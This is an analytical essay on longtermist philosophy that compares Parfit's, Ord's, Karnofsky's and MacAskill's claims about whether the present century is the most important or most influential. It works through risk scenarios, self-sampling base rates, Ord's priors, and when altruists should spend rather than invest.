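Parfit's and Ord's claims are both true in this scenario, because existential risk is far above its natural level, no other period of a few centuries is nearly as dangerous, and humanity will have a long and safe future if it gets through this century.

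How long humanity would last depends on what "very low" means. At Ord's figure for natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, it would last about a million years on average. With ten billion people per century, that makes a hundred trillion people, which MacAskill uses as a cautious estimate of the number of future people. But the chance of lasting a billion years would be less than 1 in 10⁴³⁰, which virtually rules out the civilisations that Meaning 2 requires. The EA Forum post *What is existential security* explains that even a very low risk practically guarantees a catastrophe eventually if it never falls. Lasting safety needs a risk that keeps falling or is extremely low from the start.

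Meaning 1 is undecided because it would be false if people survived the century and remained in charge of the world, even though the whole future had been at stake. In his appendix, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky writes that civilisation "could either end entirely" or change dramatically, so he may count extinction as one way for humans to stop being the main force. But he also calls the century our best opportunity to influence a large future that comes after humans as we know them, and extinction would leave no such future.

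HH comes closer to following here than in the other dangerous futures, but it still needs further assumptions. It is false in the one case in six where humanity dies out, which is the mismatch Mogensen objects to. It could also be false if humanity survives. Suppose a unit of resources spent now lowers the risk by one in a trillion, and so gains a trillionth of the value of the future. Three centuries later, people who are perfectly safe find a way to use the same amount to improve everything after them by one part in a hundred billion. They would be ten times as influential as we are, although the only real danger came in our century.

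### Constant danger

If the risk is one in six in every century, humanity will survive only five more centuries on average. Ord would then be right about the danger and that it can't last long, but humanity would not reach the safety he hopes for.

High risk now doesn't entail HH. If the risk is high but constant, HH is false. It fails even if we replace the actual number of future people with the expected number, as Mogensen suggests, because about fifty billion people are still to come on average. High risk doesn't support Restricted-HH either, which covers only the next thousand years, because cutting a constant risk by a tenth is worth the same in every century.

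Whether Parfit is right depends on what "most dangerous" means. The chance of extinction in the next three centuries is 42 per cent. Anyone who reaches the three centuries after that will face the same 42 per cent, so the two periods are equally dangerous for the people living through them. But the chance today that extinction will happen in the later period is only 24 per cent, because humanity may already be extinct by then. Parfit is right if the most dangerous period is the one in which our history is most likely to end, but if it is the one in which people face the highest risk, the next few centuries tie with all the others. On either reading, getting through them does not secure humanity's survival for good, although Parfit hoped it would.

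### A later peak

Parfit's claim still holds if the worst danger is two centuries away, provided "the next few centuries" means at least three. Ord's claim holds too. He expects something close to this if our power keeps growing faster than our wisdom, though he would hope people acted before the risk reached one in two.

Karnofsky's claims could be true or false, since AI might or might not transform the world before 2100. If the danger two centuries from now comes from the first AI able to take over, both are false, because the event he places in this century happens later.

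HH suffers most. Call the value of the safe future V, and suppose that a given effort can cut the risk in any one century by a tenth. If we make the effort now, we raise the chance of surviving this century by 1/60. But survivors still have to get through the next two centuries, and their chance of doing so is 5/6 × 1/2, or 5/12. The gain is

1/60 × 5/12 × V = V/144.

People living in the most dangerous century could cut their risk from 50 to 45 per cent and so gain V/20, since safety comes immediately afterwards. There is only a 25/36 chance that humanity will get that far, so from today's point of view their effort is worth

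25/36 × 1/20 × V = 5V/144.

That is five times as much as ours, even before counting two centuries of interest. In this scenario, a donor should try to pass money on to the people at the peak. There could be billions of them, so few of us would be likely to rank among the million most influential people. HH could still be true if the later danger were much easier to reduce now, for instance through a treaty that nobody could negotiate once the dangerous technology existed.

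### Peaceful lock-in

In this future AI becomes the main force in the world, so Meaning 1 is true. Meaning 2 is also true if the lock-in spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years. Karnofsky requires only "enough" locking in, but ten thousand years would hardly be enough.

A low risk of extinction doesn't show that Ord's estimate was too high, because he counts a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe even if everybody lives. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from Ord's book, gives two examples of how AI that only roughly shared our values could go terribly wrong without killing anyone: the shallow contentment of *Brave New World*, and *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots look after people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do.

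Suppose people hand over control willingly, the AI's values are good, and the chance of anything worse was never above one in a thousand. Ord's estimate of one in six would then be far too high, but Karnofsky's claim would still be true in both of its senses.

It might seem that nothing important was left to decide if the outcome was almost certain to be good. That would follow only if all good outcomes were equally good. If AI could lock in either a future worth 100 or one worth 60, the choice between them would matter more than anything people had ever decided. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that by humanity's potential he means all the futures we could ever create and the value of the best ones we could reach. Settling for 60 would lose a large part of that potential, but it would be odd to say that it destroyed it. (If the worse future were worth only 1, Ord would probably call it a catastrophe,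 and his estimate would no longer look too high.)

Parfit's 1984 phrase, "most important", would fit here. Of the two words he used in 2011, "decisive" would certainly fit, but "dangerous" would fit only if it covers the risk of a bad lock-in as well as extinction.

HH depends on who can affect the outcome. When MacAskill first described the lock-in view, he said it would make this century the most influential ever if we could influence which scenario happens. If five people at one company choose the AI's values and listen to nobody else, those five are extraordinarily influential and almost everyone else alive has no influence. If the values instead come from a training process that nobody understands, those five have no influence either.

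HH also requires an astronomical number of people, so it is false if the galaxy fills up with machines that aren't people in any sense. Meaning 2 would be unaffected, since it concerns all intelligent life.

### An open future

If larger transformations follow in later centuries and nothing from ours becomes permanent, Meaning 2 is false. HH is also false, because later people will have bigger decisions to make and will understand them better. Restricted-HH might still be true if those people live five thousand years from now, beyond the thousand years it covers.

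Whether Meaning 1 is true depends on who the wiser people are. If they are digital people who replaced us as the main force this century, it is true, because the later transformations would be their concern and not that of humans as we know them. But if they are humans much like us, with better schools and more experience, Meaning 1 is false, because they will have a better chance than we do to shape what replaces humanity.

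The description gives no level of risk, so we can't tell from it whether Ord is right. Parfit's claim also depends on when the largest transformation comes. He is right about the next few centuries if it comes in 2300 and is dangerous, but probably wrong if it comes in the year 9000.

### What follows from what

The later peak shows that neither Parfit's claim nor Ord's entails HH. The peaceful lock-in shows that Karnofsky's claims don't entail HH either, if nobody in that case can predict or steer the values that the AI locks in.

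HH ranks individuals by their influence, so it doesn't follow even if, as Karnofsky intends, an important century is one whose inhabitants can steer what comes later. If people this century have ten times as much influence in total as the people of some later century but are a hundred times as numerous, each has on average a tenth as much. Karnofsky's century also runs until 2100, whereas MacAskill compares our lifetimes with the times after we die. If the great opportunity comes in 2095, most of the people who could take it haven't been born. So no claim about one or more centuries is enough to establish the claim about people alive now.

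HH doesn't entail the other claims either. If a few writers today could shape the moral ideas of every later civilisation, they could be among the most influential people ever, even in a century with little danger and no great advance in AI. In such a century, Ord's estimate would be false, and so would Karnofsky's claim in both of its senses.

A few inferences do hold. HH entails Restricted-HH, because somebody who is among the million most influential people of all time must also be among the million most influential of any smaller group they belong to. Meaning 2 entails Meaning 1 as Karnofsky defines them, since he requires the same transition for both. (If an ordinary human government locked in its values across the galaxy, the century would matter enormously to all intelligent life, but it would fit neither definition.)

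If this is the most important century, it doesn't follow that the next few centuries are the most important few, even though they include it. Suppose our century scores 10 for importance and the next two score 1 each, for a total of 12. Three later centuries that score 6 each total 18, although none matters as much as ours. The inference becomes safe if lock-in settles almost everything, since no later century could then score as high as 6. In that case Meaning 2 supports Parfit's word "decisive", but it still doesn't support "dangerous".

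Ord's claim and Parfit's are also independent. A risk of one in six now doesn't make the next few centuries more dangerous than all later ones, because the danger could stay constant. And Parfit could be right even if the risk were only 2 per cent in each of the next three centuries, as long as it was lower at all other times and what happened in those centuries determined what came afterwards.

### The missing premises

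The table lists what somebody who accepts one claim would have to add in order to reach another.

| From | To | Premises to add |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's high risk now | Parfit's hinge | Falling risk: within a few centuries the risk falls to a low level and stays there |
| Parfit's hinge | Meaning 1 | Early timing: the decisive events happen before 2100. They also replace humans as the main force in the world |
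| Meaning 1 | Meaning 2 | Lasting lock-in: whoever replaces us spreads through the galaxy and keeps the same values for billions of years |
| Meaning 2 | HH | Usable leverage now: people alive today can steer the lock-in, know how, and can do more good per unit of resources than almost anyone later. The galaxy's inhabitants also count as people |
| Ord's high risk now | HH | Falling risk and usable leverage now, with no higher peak on the way. Humanity also survives and becomes astronomically numerous |

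Many forecasters now expect AI able to replace human researchers within a few years, and such early timing is easier to accept than it was when Karnofsky wrote. If they are right, "this century" and "our own lifetimes" cover the same events, which nearly removes one of the differences between Karnofsky's claims and HH. But an early arrival wouldn't show that anyone can lock in values for billions of years, or that the risk will fall afterwards.

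MacAskill points out that most arguments for thinking our time is special don't single out the present. We live early in history, on a single planet, during fast economic growth, but he thinks these facts would plausibly make any time in the next few centuries as influential as today. They may support Parfit's claim, but not the claim that people living now are the most influential.

People most easily overlook the premise of usable leverage, because a serious danger seems to call for action. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if this were the century in which humanity went extinct, there would probably be something we could do about it. That is plausible, but HH requires much more than "something". A problem may remain just as serious while each extra person who works on it adds little. Ord himself remarked that once a million people are marching about climate change, it is very hard for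 one more to make a difference.

MacAskill suggests that longtermists might have unusual leverage over extinction risk if others unusually neglect it. Ord points out that each country gets only a small share of the benefit from its own precautions, which would explain the neglect. But if governments neglect the risk for that reason, they will probably go on neglecting it. The risk is then less likely to fall, and we are less likely to get the long, safe future that would make our efforts so valuable. Someone who relies on both unusual neglect and falling risk has to expect the neglect to last long enough to give us leverage, then end soon enough for the risk to fall.

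## Is it too improbable that we live at such a time?

MacAskill argues that, before we look at any evidence about whether the risk will fall or whether anyone can steer a lock-in, HH is so improbable that only extraordinarily strong arguments could make it believable. He argues separately that people's influence has grown through history and will probably keep growing.

### The base-rate argument

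The argument relies on what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. Before looking at the evidence, you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. So if m people out of n have some property, the probability that you are one of them is m/n. For example, Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing yet about her own sense of humour should put her chance of being among the hundred funniest people in the country at about 1 in 54,000.

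MacAskill applies the rule to influence. His figure for the people still to come on Earth alone is 10,000 trillion. The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars. If our descendants settled one star in a thousand, with as many people around each as on Earth, a trillion trillion people would be still to come. The chance of being among the million most influential is then

10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 1 / 10¹⁸,

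or one in a million trillion. That is about as likely as dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million, which is more like winning a lottery.

Evidence can raise a low probability by an amount that depends on the Bayes factor, or how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To raise the probability of HH from one in a hundred million to one in ten, we would need evidence about ten million times more likely if HH is true than if it is false. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the factor would have to be about a hundred thousand trillion.

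For comparison, a medical trial that is barely statistically significant has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would be enough, since their combined factor is 3¹⁵, or about 14 million. But the arguments for a time of perils or a coming lock-in are not much like independent trials. MacAskill describes them as informal arguments about future events, with little data behind them and little close scrutiny from outside critics. He sees no good reason to give them much more weight than a single well-run trial.

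### Why HH is "fishy"

A low starting probability is not enough of an objection by itself, because extremely improbable things happen all the time. A pack of cards has about 10⁶⁸ possible orders, so whatever order you deal had a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸ beforehand. You still rightly believe what you see on the table.

Now suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the same for diamonds, and so on. A shuffle is exactly as unlikely to produce this order as any other, but another explanation is that nobody shuffled the pack. Even if you had thought there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, it is now about 10⁶⁵ times more likely than a shuffle that produced this order by luck. A jumbled order has no such alternative explanation. MacAskill calls a claim fishy when it is improbable and some other reasonably plausible hypothesis would explain why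 it seems true.

The hinge of history claim is suspect because people may be reasoning badly about their own importance. They see present events close up, take past ones for granted and can't picture future ones. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to destroy the feudal lords and unify the world because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill adds that people like himself, who want the world to do more to prevent extinction, have a motive to overstate the danger.

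In his 2019 post, MacAskill tried to estimate how often people would wrongly get the impression that they live at the most influential time. He supposed that people in one of the past hundred centuries had evidence for this about as strong as ours. He considers this a low guess, given the rise of several world religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and two world wars. If people at the real most influential time would certainly have such evidence, it is a hundred times as likely at that time as at others. That would raise a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

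The guess depends on whether those people's evidence was as strong as ours. Many people during the Reformation expected the world to end, but none of them could point to a weapon that might end it. If no century before 1945 belongs on the list, the factor could be higher, but with a record of only a hundred centuries, we can't justify a factor much above a hundred.

In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Wiblin raised the worry that someone who reasons like this might not recognise a decisive moment even in the middle of one. He imagined a person who sees somebody about to start a nuclear war and concludes that it must be a hallucination. MacAskill replied that if you were president of the United States and your staff had just built the first human-level AI, you would have extremely strong evidence that the moment was decisive. He thought the evidence people had in 2020 was much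 weaker.

### We already know that we are early

Most of the improbability of HH comes from how early we live, and we have excellent evidence that we do live early. About a hundred billion people have lived so far. If a trillion trillion people ever live, the chance of being among the first hundred billion is one in ten trillion. Yet anyone who accepts that humanity has a vast future has to accept that we are among those first hundred billion.

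If half of the million most influential people ever live this early, then 500,000 of the first hundred billion people are among the most influential, or 1 in 200,000. This figure doesn't depend on the total of a trillion trillion people, so it would be the same if the future were a million times larger. The chance is higher for someone who knows about the opportunities and wants to use them than for an early person picked at random.

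Critics on the EA Forum pressed this point, and MacAskill accepts much of it. He said in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that it makes little difference whether you start at one in a million or one in a trillion, because learning how early you live raises the probability correspondingly. The answer depends on what share of the most influential people live early. That share depends on how the world works, so it can't be derived from the self-sampling assumption. MacAskill agrees that several facts about our time should raise our estimate, but he already allows for them in giving a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance that ours is the most influential century.

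Some people find it hard to believe that we live so early in human history. They may conclude that humanity will end soon, or that we live in a simulation that later people run to study their past. In his post, MacAskill discusses a version of the simulation idea in which later people would simulate the most influential time more often than other times because they would be especially curious about it. He is reluctant to rely on this, and prefers the more ordinary explanation that the arguments for our importance are not very strong.

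### Mogensen's arithmetic

The calculation with a trillion trillion people assumes that humanity will survive. Mogensen suggested building the expected number of future people into the claim instead. He shows that we can't dismiss this change on the grounds that one divided by an enormous expected number is still tiny, because that is the wrong calculation.

Suppose a party will have either 2 guests or 98, with an even chance of each, and you are one of them. The expected number of guests is 50, but your chance of being the host's favourite guest is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/98, or about 26 per cent, rather than 1 in 50. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the party is small.

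The same holds for future populations. Let N be the number of people who are alive now or will live later, counted in millions. If N is some particular number n, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/n. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N),

the expectation of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1/E(N). Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation. In that case N is 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000. That is about thirteen orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion.

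The correction is right, but it supports the hinge of history claim less than the increase of thirteen orders of magnitude suggests. All the extra probability comes from the future in which nobody follows us, where we only have to be more influential than one another. On these figures, if you learned that you were among the million most influential people still to live, you should infer that you almost certainly belonged to the last generation. MacAskill conceded Kiely's point but then set such futures aside, partly because being among the most influential people matters much less in a small population than in a vast one.

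The formula also doesn't distinguish between a catastrophe that people could have prevented and one that they couldn't. If an unstoppable burst of radiation had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone next year, the formula would still give 1 in 77,000. People who fail to prevent an avoidable extinction may well have lived at a decisive time, but that depends on what they could have done, not on how few people came after them.

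Mogensen's arithmetic does show that an astronomically large expected future is not enough to make the claim incredible. Raising the claim's probability from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 takes evidence about 8,600 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, which is a lot but far less than a hundred thousand trillion.

The effect is even larger for centuries. Kiely calculated that if the risk of extinction were 1 per cent in every century, the probability that ours is the most influential century from now on would start at about 4.65 per cent. At a constant risk of one in six, the same method gives about 36 per cent. These probabilities are high only because few centuries would follow ours.

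### Ord's preference for early times

In the comments on MacAskill's post, Ord wrote that he disagreed most with the starting probability. MacAskill had treated every century in a long future as equally likely to be the most influential. Ord thinks that when a range extends indefinitely in one direction, the probability should shrink along it.

His further reason, which is specific to this subject, was that extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once. Suppose every century has a 1 per cent chance of such an event, provided none has happened before. The chance that it happens in the first century is 1 per cent, in the 101st about 0.37 per cent, and in the 1,001st about 1 in 2.3 million.

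Nobody knows the true chance per century, so Ord estimates it with a rule for events that have never happened. The best-known such rule is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds two imaginary periods to the record, one with the event and one without. After n real periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). Ord prefers a variant called the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a period of each kind and gives 1/(2n + 2). If no such event has happened in the roughly 2,000 centuries that *Homo sapiens* has existed, as Ord supposes, the chance for this century is about 1 in 4,000.

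The prior probability that we live at such a time rises a great deal if we count people instead of centuries, as Ord prefers, because the next century then makes up about a twentieth of human history. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of about 5 per cent, and the Jeffreys prior about 2.5 per cent. Ord thinks the available evidence could easily raise the probability above 10 per cent.

He also pointed out that MacAskill's conclusion requires great confidence in one method of choosing a starting probability. If you think there is only a 10 per cent chance that Ord's method is right, your starting probability is still at least 0.1 × 2.5 per cent, or 1 in 400, however tiny the figure from the other method is.

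MacAskill replied that he and Ord were giving probabilities to different claims. Ord's rule is for estimating the chance that a pivotal event happens, whereas MacAskill wants to know whether we are the most influential people. Another commenter illustrated the difference with names. The first year in which anybody was called Steve should come fairly early in the history of names, but we have no such reason to expect the year with the most Steves to come early.

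If we do apply the rule to superlatives, it gives strange answers. By Laplace's rule, the first person who ever lived should have thought there was a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person knew that billions would follow. Or suppose there will be exactly three people. The chances that each of them is the most influential add up to

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4,

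although one of them must be.

Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for ordinary superlatives when the total population is known. He would use it when the total is radically uncertain, or when an event at one time rules out later ones. This seems to meet the objection, since the missing quarter is the chance that a pivotal event doesn't happen during any of the three lives. But it also means that Ord's 2.5 or 5 per cent is the probability of a pivotal event. To get to HH, we must also assume that people alive today can influence the event, and Ord acknowledges that this matters.

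Two of the other objections are harder to meet. The result depends heavily on when we start counting, and MacAskill asks why we should start with *Homo sapiens* and not with the first mammals or the industrial revolution. The rule also gives the same probability to every event that has never happened. A lock-in of fascist values would be as likely as a lock-in of any values at all, which is impossible unless no other values could be locked in. Ord granted that this is a problem and suggested first estimating how long each kind of event might take, then using the rule only to account for the time that has passed without it. That is sensible, but the result would then depend largely on the first estimate.

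In his chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He agrees that early people are more likely to be influential, but he thinks the reasons for this are facts about the world, which should count as evidence rather than as part of the starting probability. If people calculate consistently, they get the same answer wherever they put these facts. The real disagreement is about how quickly influence should fall with time. Earlier people have more descendants to affect, but this makes little difference, since the first person who ever lived has only about twice as many people after her as the person in the middle. The possibility of an early lock-in matters much more.

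### Karnofsky and the growth of the economy

Karnofsky writes that an argument much like MacAskill's is close to what was once his biggest hesitation about the "most important century" claim. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, any given century has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

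He replies that civilisation began only about 10,000 years ago, and people have already built computers and begun to explore the solar system. He therefore thinks it reasonable to expect that people will launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give this a 10 per cent chance of happening within the next 100 centuries. Either way, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for the launch.

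This is much higher than 1 in 10 million, but Karnofsky gets it by asking in which century the galactic civilisation begins, instead of which of tens of millions of centuries is the most important. The two questions have the same answer if the civilisation's beginning settles what happens afterwards. They might not if the civilisation could still change its character a million years later, so this step depends on lock-in, which Karnofsky himself considers a weak point.

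He admits that 1 in 1,000 is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate of 15 to 30 per cent. He adds, among other points, that the economy can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about 8,000 years. Karnofsky also reckons, in *This Can't Go On*, that the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history.

Some readers objected that people might keep making life better through creativity, without using more and more materials. Karnofsky replies in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that, by his arithmetic, people would eventually have to create more value from each atom in the galaxy than the whole world economy produces today.

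MacAskill considers fast growth the best argument that our time is unusually influential. If certain inventions will decide the future, they are more likely to appear in a period that produces inventions quickly. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth. Such growth can't last much more than ten thousand years, so there is then at least a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls within those years.

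He also sees a disadvantage in fast growth. In a stable world, patient altruists could fund very long projects that everyone else neglects, but such plans are likely to fail when technology keeps changing unpredictably.

Ten thousand years contain a hundred centuries, so a 10 per cent chance spread evenly over them comes to 1 in 1,000 for each. This is where Karnofsky starts, and it is also the bottom of the range that MacAskill gave in 2019. So the two agree more than their conclusions suggest. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to Karnofsky's 15 per cent takes a Bayes factor of about 180, and getting to 30 per cent takes about 430. Even the factor of 100 that MacAskill tried out in his post would raise 1 in 1,000 to about 9 per cent. (The comparison is rough, because some of the evidence behind that factor may be the same fast growth that led to 1 in 1,000.)

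Karnofsky rests the remainder of his case on AI. People built the first programmable electronic computers less than a century ago, and researchers have been trying to build human-level AI only since about 1956. The coming decades will therefore contain a large share of all the effort made up to then. The report that gave him a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100 uses rules like Laplace's rule of succession to turn this reasoning into a probability.

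Choosing a starting date is less of a problem for that method than for Ord's, because it can use researchers' time and computing power instead of years. Even if people had in some sense been trying to build AI since the beginning of civilisation, most of the work would fall in recent and coming decades. However, this helps only with predicting when AI will arrive.

Karnofsky objects more generally to arguments from low starting probabilities. Somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead those people to deny it. MacAskill could reply that the same reasoning keeps people in every other century from wrongly believing that theirs is the most important. But a rule of always denying it, whatever the evidence, would do the same, and it could never identify the most important century.

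### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill's inductive argument doesn't depend on any starting probability. He argues that people's influence has been increasing, mainly because they know more and have better opportunities. Knowledge and opportunities will probably keep improving, so the people we could pass our resources to will probably be more influential than we are.

He begins with an educated European in 1600, who believed that mice grew out of piles of straw and that werewolves lived in Belgium. This European would also have thought slavery natural and women inferior. Nobody at the time knew that an asteroid or a supervolcano could threaten humanity, and nobody could have done anything about it. If this European had money to spend on the long-run future, we would surely prefer to spend it ourselves.

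The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear, because people could already have known about some of the dangers of new technology. But scientists didn't work out the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s, and the ethics of how many people there should be became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill admitted that people could have worried about AI and engineered germs as far back as the 1950s, earlier than he had thought.

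As a check, MacAskill asks how much people in different periods could help their contemporaries. In 1920 the world was poorer than it is now and more people needed help, but nobody had cheap medicines that could save the world's poorest people. By 1970 such medicines existed, and the eradication of smallpox did an enormous amount of good for its cost. But donors at the time had no reliable way of knowing which projects would succeed.

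He expects later people to look back on us in a similar way. We don't know how large a disaster civilisation could survive, how to forecast more than a few years ahead, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. But altruists have reasons not to wait for ever, since learning will eventually slow down and every generation that waits has less of the future left to affect.

Part of the argument depends on what moral progress is. Suppose a Victorian could either spend a fortune on his own ideals or leave it to us, and we would spend it on ideals he rejects. He should leave it to us if there are moral truths that we understand better than he did, but he has no reason to if our values are merely different from his. MacAskill leans towards the view that there are such truths, but he accepts that on a simple version of the other view, even a poorly informed Victorian might do better to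 spend the fortune himself.

Mogensen doubts the line between spending and investing, and he also finds the premise itself surprising. Causes come before their effects, so people in the past could affect everything we can affect, and us as well. He thinks we can be more influential than they were only because MacAskill's definition leaves out investment, which may include most of what past people achieved through later people.

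Mogensen also uses the self-sampling assumption to challenge MacAskill's inductive argument, which implies that ours is the most influential time yet. At least a hundred billion people have lived, so before we consider other evidence, the chance that we are among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill says little about whether people in 1600 had more influence than people in 1200. He compares several past dates with today, which could show that today is unusual without showing that influence has risen steadily.

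MacAskill can reply that historical evidence overcomes the low starting probability. We plainly know far more than people did in 1600, and knowledge builds on itself, which explains why influence would rise. But this evidence is informal, since no trial or precise measurement supports it. If it can overcome odds of 100,000 to one, he can't dismiss the arguments for HH just because they are informal.

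Knowing more doesn't help people who can no longer change anything. Suppose we have a 30 per cent chance of choosing the right project, and people a century from now will have a 60 per cent chance. If there is a one in six chance that extinction or lock-in comes first, waiting gives 5/6 × 60 per cent, or 50 per cent, which is clearly better. If the risk of extinction or lock-in is 60 per cent, waiting gives 24 per cent, and we should act now. MacAskill accepts that this risk matters but treats it as a reason to discount the future, not as part of influentialness. So even if influence is certain to rise, a donor also needs to know how likely extinction or lock-in is to come first.

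### Which claims the arguments reach

The base-rate argument is hardest on claims that pick out a small group from a large one. Suppose humanity lasts ten million centuries, with a billion people per century on each settled world. These are the starting probabilities if every century and every person is equally likely to come out on top, taking Parfit's "next few centuries" to mean five:

| Claim | If people stay on Earth | If they settle 100 million stars |
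|---|---|---|
| The most important five centuries are the next five | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |
| The most important century is this one | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| You are among the million most influential people | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million trillion |

Settling the galaxy adds people but no centuries, so it makes HH a hundred million times less probable without changing the probability of the other two claims. Karnofsky's Meaning 1 compares our century with fewer others than Meaning 2 does, because it concerns only a century's importance for humans as we know them, and there may not be many more centuries with such humans.

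A chance of one in two million still seems to count against Parfit's claim, but the facts that make our time unusual support his claim most. If each of the next thousand centuries has a 1 in 1,000 chance, five of them together have a 1 in 200 chance, and a hundred have a 1 in 10 chance. MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he doubts that they are alive now.

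The base-rate argument doesn't apply to Ord's estimate of one in six, because that estimate doesn't rank our time against others. MacAskill said in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that he wasn't arguing that existential risk is low. The argument applies only to Ord's further claim that this is the most important era in human history.

The inductive argument is about how much good people can do, so it has little bearing on Parfit's or Ord's claims. It affects Karnofsky's claims only to the extent that they require people alive this century to find actions that help.

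The improbability argument is mainly against Restricted-HH, the claim that we are among the most influential people of the next thousand years. If a hundred billion people live in that time, the chance of being among the million most influential starts at 1 in 100,000. The facts that make our time unusual can't raise that chance much, because they may be true of most of those people too. A donor deciding whether to wait can therefore learn more from how fast knowledge is growing, and how soon a lock-in might come, than from the possibility that a trillion trillion people will live in space.

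## Whether it matters if our time is the most important or only very important

A donor might wonder why anybody argues about whether our century is the most important. If an engineered plague could kill everyone this century, people should try to prevent it even if the century is only the third most important. In his chapter, MacAskill considers the objection that we could perhaps claim only that our time is enormously influential, rather than the most influential, and change very little else.

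Karnofsky sometimes talks as if the difference were small. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said there was a really good chance that this is the most important century, or is at least "very high up there on the list". He also wasn't sure that much of his thinking would still follow if the chance were only 0.1 per cent.

In 2019 MacAskill found it plausible that longtermists should put significant resources into whatever would be best if the hinge claim were true, whether they gave the claim a probability of 30 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The lower probability divides the expected value of those activities by 300, if they are worth little when the claim is false. An activity that would be a million times better than the next best option if the claim were true would still have a much higher expected value, but one that would be only a hundred times better would have a lower one. So the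 probability may matter a great deal for some choices and hardly at all for others.

### What the superlative implies about AI

One of MacAskill's two answers to the objection concerns what people can consistently believe. On the view he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the arrival of superintelligence is the decisive moment for the whole of civilisation. Someone who holds that view can't also call our time only very influential. Anyone who can't believe that we are among the most influential people ever has to reject the view, and rejecting it may change what they do about AI.

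This inference assumes that people alive today can steer the outcome. In the peaceful lock-in described earlier, AI settles the future, but perhaps nobody can predict or choose its values. So someone who disbelieves HH could still accept the rest of the story about superintelligence and doubt only that we can affect how it goes. That would also change their plans, since they would have little reason to spend money on trying.

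*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a reply to MacAskill's chapter, suggests a softer story instead, in which a lock-in would probably end after a time that is moderate by cosmic standards. If it lasted ten million years out of a billion, the people who chose its values would determine 1 per cent of the future, and somebody later might determine more. But ten million years is still about two thousand times as long as civilisation has existed. Anyone who accepted the softer story would give up the claim that our time is the most important, but would still have ample reason to care which values the AI has. MacAskill's answer therefore works only against people who insist on the strict version.

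### What happens to money that waits

His other answer is that the difference matters because longtermists can send resources to a later time if it is even more influential than ours.

The usual way is to invest. At the 5 per cent return mentioned earlier, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. But if the world economy grows at 4 per cent a year, it will be about 2,550 times as large by then, so a fund's share of it rises only about sevenfold.

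The right figure depends on what the donor wants to buy. If a dose of vaccine costs the same in 200 years as it does today, the fund will pay for 17,000 times as many doses. If the donor wants to influence what governments do or which technologies people develop, her money competes with everyone else's, so its share of the total is a better guide. Longtermists mostly want this kind of influence, so the sevenfold gain seems safer to rely on.

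Both figures assume that the money survives. Over two centuries, a government might confiscate it, a war might destroy it, or the trustees might come to prefer other causes. The effect of even a small yearly risk is large, as these illustrative rates show:

| Yearly chance of losing the fund | Chance that it lasts 200 years | Expected growth in money | Expected growth as a share of the world economy |
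|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17,000-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.5% | 37% | 6,300-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1% | 13% | 2,300-fold | 0.9-fold |
| 2% | 1.8% | 300-fold | 0.12-fold |

A 1 per cent yearly chance of loss almost exactly cancels a one-percentage-point advantage in growth, however long the donor waits. The money would still buy many more doses of vaccine, but on average it would buy no more influence than it does now.

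The same calculation should include extinction and lock-in, because either could make the money useless. If Ord's risk of one in six per century lasted for both centuries, it would cut the sevenfold gain to a little under fivefold. MacAskill's chapter deals with this risk only in a footnote. *Some initial thoughts* rightly calls this strange, since the decision may depend on the risk.

We can now state a rule for a donor too small to use up the best opportunities. Let G be the growth in the fund's share of the world economy, and p the chance that the money reaches a later time and can still do good there. If we measure resources as shares of the world economy, she should spend now when, for every later time she could save for,

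influentialness now / influentialness later > G × p.

If money saved for 200 years would grow sevenfold with no risk of loss, spending it now is better only if today's opportunities are more than seven times as good as those in 200 years. Today's opportunities need only be about as good as the later ones if there is a 1 per cent risk each year of losing the savings.

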